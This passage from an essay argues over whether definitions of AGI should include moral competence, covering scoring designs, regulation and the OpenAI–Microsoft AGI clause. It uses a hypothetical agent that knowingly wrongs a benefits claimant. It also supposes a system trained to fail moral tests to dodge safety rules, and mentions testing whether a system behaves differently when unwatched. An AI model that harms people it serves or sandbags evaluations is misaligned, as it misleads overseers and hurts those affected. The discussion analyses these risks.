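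A later paper by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), describes two mistakes that apply here. One is to present a choice about values as purely technical, and their examples include Legg and Hutter's measure. The other is to adopt a goal because of incentives or luck when it has too little scientific or social merit. They think economic definitions of AGI make this mistake.

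If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, nobody can defend a list that omits morality by calling it objective. But a choice that depends on values can still be a good one. Burnell and colleagues, who put alignment with human values outside their ten faculties, could defend that choice on moral grounds. They could say that they want people to see clearly what a system can do because a capable system may be dangerous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to definitions that contain values, but they want authors to state those values and give other people a say in them.

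### Is AGI just a technical term?

Someone could use "AGI" as a convenient yardstick for comparing systems without implying that it captures everything valuable about human minds, just as an engineer can rate a motor in horsepower without implying anything about the worth of a horse. *Levels of AGI* starts from roughly this position. It aims to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

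*Unsocial Intelligence* replies that the best yardstick for progress may not be the best one for risk, so choosing a single yardstick means deciding which purpose matters most. The paper also discusses the engineering standard for grading self-driving cars by level of automation, which inspired *Levels of AGI*. The standard's creators wanted to simplify communication, but critics argue that it also promoted one vision of future transport, led by experts and centred on automated vehicles.

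Still, a researcher who writes "AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it" probably does no harm to anyone's self-image. The defence fails when companies use the word for its associations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". People don't talk about horsepower this way. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

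This suggests a more specific harm than the one Vallor describes. Many people's idea of an intelligent person includes honesty and a social conscience. If they hear that a machine has human-level intelligence, some will assume it has these qualities too, and the company will benefit from an assumption its definition doesn't support. One remedy would be to add a moral test to the definition. A simpler one would be to state, whenever the label appears, that it implies nothing about the system's conduct.

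### What a moral requirement would do to rules

Suppose a country requires independent safety tests for every AGI, and its definition of AGI includes moral motivation. Agent B, which understands that stopping the claimant's payments is wrong but doesn't care, would not count as AGI, so its developer could skip the tests even though they are meant for machines like B. If the definition included moral competence but not moral motivation, B would have to be tested, but agent A, which never notices the wrong, might not.

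A company could also exploit the definition to avoid the tests by training its system to fail the moral questions while keeping every other ability. The rule would then reward the company for making its system morally worse, or at least making it look that way.

A rule based on how smart a system is would have the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, want AI companies to agree on such limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. If the measure of smartness included moral sense, a callous system would count as less smart than a kind one with the same abilities, so it would reach each limit later and could become more powerful before any safeguard applied.

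Regulators can avoid the difficulty by basing rules on specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI's safety framework works this way. According to Axios, the company placed Astra in its "critical" category for cybersecurity because the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It then restricted the most powerful of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could do both without deciding whether Astra was AGI or had a conscience.

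Public oversight of Astra doesn't seem to have depended on the label either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) describes the American review of the model as voluntary, and notes that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The loophole therefore matters mostly to people who write future laws. But a great deal of money in private contracts has depended on whether a system was AGI.

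### A contract that turned on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft and keep whatever came afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the companies' public statements and press reports. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most valuable work, which was too vague for a contract because the charter doesn't specify how anyone would establish that. According to a report Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement between the companies set a profit test for AGI of $100 billion, roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors.

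OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models to developers through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, until AGI.
- The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.
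- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, limits on computing power would apply.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again. Microsoft's licence continues to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reads the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

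None of the AGI tests that the companies disclosed or journalists reported included the system's conduct, though the full contract is not public. The profit test would have counted money that a system could make by cheating customers, provided the investors received it. The "appropriate safety guardrails" in the 2025 terms applied to Microsoft's rights over models developed after AGI and were not a condition for AGI.

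A moral requirement would probably not have improved the contract. Suppose the panel had needed to find a system morally competent before declaring it AGI, and OpenAI had built one that could do almost any job but regularly missed obvious wrongs. The system would not have counted as AGI, so Microsoft would have kept its exclusive rights and the companies would have kept sharing revenue. OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to argue that the moral test was too strict, and Microsoft to argue that it was too easy. The public would have gained very little, because the contract decided who could profit from the system and did not address whether anyone should release it.

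Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, uses the agreement to show why we should ask who writes a definition of AGI, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can revise it. Until 2025, OpenAI apparently made the initial decision on whether AGI had been reached, while having a commercial interest in the answer. The two companies revised the arrangement twice within seven years, which they could do because both had signed the contract. A country that borrows a company's definition for its own laws has no similar right to renegotiate it.

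### Whose morality?

Who writes the definition matters more when it includes moral tests. Two experts who disagree about whether a system can do algebra can usually settle it by giving the system more problems. If they disagree about whether a benefits office should suspend payments during an investigation, more test questions won't help, and whoever writes the answer key will decide. Officials who work to a budget might choose a different answer from people who live on the payments.

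Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that definitions of AGI mostly come from people with a lot of influence over AI, and seldom from those it is most likely to harm. They think publishing the reasoning behind a definition would not be enough to fix this, because most people lack the specialist knowledge to propose an alternative. They compare the problem to one at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of its summary for policymakers, so poorer countries have much less influence on what the summary includes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest combining expert advice with methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue.

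Aguilera Briones calls most countries "definition-takers", meaning that they buy and regulate AI according to thresholds that others wrote. The nineteen countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, although they produce some 6.6% of the world's output, so they are unlikely to write the tests that everyone else uses. A cheaper option is to develop enough expertise to challenge a borrowed definition, record where it fails local people and refuse particular revisions. The proposal is untested, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, but it would suit a moral test especially well, because a country could accept the questions on fraud and cruelty and dispute the ones on, say, duties to elderly parents.

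The problem of power remains if morality is left off the list, because the people who write the list still decide that moral judgement won't count, and those affected have no more say in that decision than they would in a moral test. But leaving morality out at least doesn't require anyone to say which moral views are correct.

A moral score might also give a machine authority it doesn't deserve. If the claimant appealed, the benefits office might reply that its system scored 96% for moral judgement, higher than most judges would. Even if B earned that score honestly, it would show that B can recognise and explain a wrong, while the office would be using it as evidence that B had not committed one. Myers and Everett found that people tend to trust an AI more when they hear that it is more intelligent, partly because they expect it to have better motives. It is a reasonable guess that a high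 moral score would increase this misplaced trust.

### Four designs

Someone drawing up a list of abilities for AGI has at least four options. They can leave morality out, add moral competence as one more ability, require every AGI to reach a minimum level of it, or report the system's conduct in a separate profile.

The scoring system devised by Hendrycks and colleagues can illustrate the difference between the middle two options. They give GPT-5 a total of 57% across ten equally weighted domains. If *T* is that total and *m* is the score in a new moral domain, the new total is

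(10*T* + *m*) / 11

Nobody has measured *m* for GPT-5 on such a scale, so these figures are only illustrative. If the model scored zero for moral competence, its total would fall from 57% to 51.8% (570/11), still far above GPT-4's 27%. With full marks, its total would rise to 60.9% (670/11), about nine points higher than with a zero. A model that scored zero could also get back to 57% without any moral improvement, by raising its score for storing long-term memories from 0 to 57.

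If morality were added as an eleventh domain, any score above 57 on it would raise GPT-5's total. Language models generally do well on tests of moral knowledge, and their scores have tended to rise with their general capability. Adding the domain might therefore make current systems look closer to AGI, which is probably the opposite of what people who want to add it intend.

The same weakness affects abilities other than morality. GPT-5 already scores zero for storing long-term memories, and in *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new can really be called generally intelligent. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for failures. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. The ordinary average of 100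 and 25 is 62.5, but their geometric mean is √(100 × 25), or 50. GPT-5's total was 58% in an earlier version of the scores, and it falls to 16% with the geometric mean.

In the same illustration, the geometric mean with GPT-5's current scores is about 15%. A zero on morality would reduce it to about 5%, and full marks would raise it to about 18%, so moral failure would now lower the score substantially. But a single true zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. The published 16% corresponds to using a millionth of full marks. A thousandth would give about 31%, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

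The case for a stricter average may not apply to morality either. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, so that poor working memory, for example, limits reasoning. A moral failure doesn't clearly limit anything else on the list. B and A can both do arithmetic, and the brain-injured patients who never learned moral rules had normal intelligence. A designer could still make moral failure reduce the total sharply, but would have to justify this by how much morality matters, because there is little evidence that moral failure makes a system less able in other ways.

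The table shows how B and C would fare under each design if both had full marks in the ten existing domains, ignoring the small test of commonsense morality within them, and C scored zero for moral competence. These scores are again illustrative.

| Design | Agent B (understands but doesn't care) | Agent C (follows a rule it doesn't understand) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave morality out | 100%; counts as AGI | 100%; counts as AGI |
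| Add competence as an eleventh domain | 100%; counts as AGI | 90.9%; fails if AGI requires 100%, but would pass at 90% |
| Make competence a pass mark | Counts as AGI | Does not count as AGI |
| Report conduct separately | Counts as AGI; the profile records that it stopped the payments | Counts as AGI; the profile records good conduct where its rule applies and failures where it doesn't |

Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, so a system must get full marks in every domain to qualify. The average becomes a problem when people use the total to track progress or choose a lower threshold, because high scores in some domains can then offset low scores in others.

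A pass mark for competence would stop C from qualifying as AGI, however brilliant it was at everything else. That may be right if the purpose is to describe a human-like mind, but C would then escape any safety law that applied only to AGI. B would still qualify. Requiring good conduct as well would exclude B, but B would then escape the law too.

Pass marks also give the most power to whoever writes the answers. Suppose a moral test has 100 questions, 25 of them contested, and a pass mark of 80. A system that gives the agreed answer to the other 75 but disagrees with the answer key on every contested question scores 75 and fails. If moral competence were instead one of eleven domains in an average, the same 25 answers would lower the system's overall score by about 2.3 points.

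Only the last design distinguishes B from an agent that cares, or at least from one that behaves as if it does. A useful profile for the benefits office would record how often a system wrongly stops payments, what it does when a case falls outside its rules, and whether it acts differently when nobody appears to be checking. The profile would not change which systems count as AGI, so a capable but callous machine would still be subject to any rule that applied to AGI. Evaluators would have to repeat the tests after every significant round of training, because a system's conduct can change while its abilities stay much the same.

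People may not read the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting scores for every domain, but their abstract gives the two totals, which are easier to remember. A separate profile also wouldn't resolve Vallor's complaint, because the headline figure for intelligence would still exclude compassion and justice.

A regulator or company could make the profile harder to ignore by setting a minimum standard of conduct for releasing a system, whether or not it is called AGI. B would then count as AGI but still could not be used in the benefits office. OpenAI did something similar when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct.
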